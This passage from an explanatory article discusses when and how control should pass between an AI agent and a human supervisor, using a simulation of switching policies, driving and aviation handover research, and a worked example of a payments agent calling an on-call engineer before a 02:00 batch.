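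Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. The comparison model allowed for some features of each session, but a hard task may still produce several errors for the same underlying reason. A supervisor who takes over can break a chain of errors by cleaning up the existing ones, but if the errors come from the difficulty of the task, she will face the same difficulty.

The rest of the study simulates a supervisor who can let the AI work alone or take charge herself. Taking charge carries a larger penalty but lets her check the work, which weakens the effect of past errors. A program learned when to switch between the two. The scores below combine the quality of the work with penalties for operation, checking, risk and switching, and a higher score (closer to zero) is better.

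| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Switching, knowing only the number of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switching, knowing their timing as well | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best, knowing the true error rates | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching control based on recent errors beat both fixed arrangements. When the human started in control, switching without knowing the timing was worse than never switching. Handing control back and forth evidently helps only with good information about when to do it.

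The best amount of human control depended heavily on the model's assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge for 0.9% of the time if errors were half as contagious as in the main simulation, and 73.6% if they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the human's operating cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut her share of the time in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company that doesn't know these quantities can't use the model to set a takeover rule.

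The model also leaves out much of what makes an urgent takeover difficult. It assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. She chooses how urgently to take over, but the switch happens at a random moment. If the average wait is two minutes, there is a 37% chance that she still isn't in control after two minutes. The researchers say that emergency stops fall outside the model. The model also assumes that she works at full competence as soon as she takes over, which is unrealistic for somebody whose attention was elsewhere, as shown by the drivers who swerved without checking their blind spot.

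### Handing over in stages

A handover works better if the system starts it before the need is certain. The payments engineer might need three minutes to understand the situation, and switching to the backup takes two, so she must answer by 01:55 to save the 02:00 batch. Allowing twelve minutes for her to answer means calling at 01:43, when it may still seem likely that the agent will finish the repair itself.

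The system should also keep things safe while the supervisor reads. A car at 120 km/h that detects an obstacle 7 seconds ahead can brake gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it sounds the warning. It then reaches the obstacle after 10 seconds, at 48 km/h, so the driver has three more seconds to respond and less speed to deal with, provided that the traffic behind has room. The payments agent can similarly finish its current group of records, start no new changes and ask the bank for a later slot.

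A message should begin with the decision the supervisor has to make. Drivers taking over from an automated car typically start to act after 2.7 seconds, which is long enough to hear about seven words. Anything important after that may arrive when the person has already committed to an action. "Switch to the backup or hold payments?" fits within that limit, and the details needed to decide can follow.

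Control can also pass in stages. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied a car that, when it reaches its limit, asks the driver to monitor it rather than take over completely. The Colorado pilots might have welcomed such an option, since they left Autoland engaged partly because of its all-or-nothing design. In the payments case, the engineer could read the logs while the agent kept the database stable, then take over the repair once she was ready.

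An intermediate stage is dangerous if it is unclear who is in charge. At Nagoya, the pilots and the autopilot were both flying the aircraft, in opposite directions. In the 2013 simulator experiment, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. That rule is clear, but a driver who grabs the wheel in surprise loses the car's help before understanding the situation.

Pilots avoid confusion about who is in control with a spoken exchange in which one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". The payments agent could say, "I've stopped making changes. Say 'I have control' to take over the database." Until the supervisor says it, the agent remains responsible for holding the safe state. Once she does, the software should withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, so that they can't both edit the same records, and show on her screen that she is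 in control. A stop command must still work immediately, without this exchange, because she doesn't need to understand the repair to stop the agent.

### Whether early warnings are worth the extra calls

The main objection to warning early is that many warnings will prove needless. Suppose that at 01:43 there is a 30% chance that the agent will need the engineer, and that by 01:50 it is clear whether she is needed. If the agent waits until 01:50, it calls her on 30 nights in 100, but she has only five minutes to pick up and misses the deadline on about nine of those nights. If it calls at 01:43 every night, she misses the deadline on only one or two nights in 100, but 70 of the 100 calls are needless.

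On the scale used earlier, the 70 extra calls add a loss of 140. Avoiding seven missed deadlines prevents a loss of 142 if holding the batch is rated at 20, so the two policies are almost equal. The early calls are a waste if holding is rated at only 5, and clearly worthwhile if a missed deadline is rated at 100. The calculation leaves out one drawback of calling early, which is that needless calls tend to make her slower to respond to later ones.

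Sending a text first can reduce the number of calls. At 01:43 the agent could text "Repair may miss the 02:00 batch. I may call at 01:50" without asking for a reply. This suits an engineer who is awake on a night shift, and the driving studies suggest that people respond a little faster to a request they expect. It helps little if the engineer is asleep at home, because a silent text won't wake her and a loud one disturbs her as much as a call.

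Better predictions help in both cases, and a record of recent errors could improve them. Suppose the record lets the agent separate 40 nights with a 60% chance of needing her from 60 nights with a 10% chance. If the agent calls early only on the first 40, it makes 16 needless calls instead of 70 and avoids between five and six of the seven missed deadlines. The extra calls then cost 32 and save about 114. Those percentages are invented, and the measured gain from error histories is modest, so the company should check its own records before relying on them.
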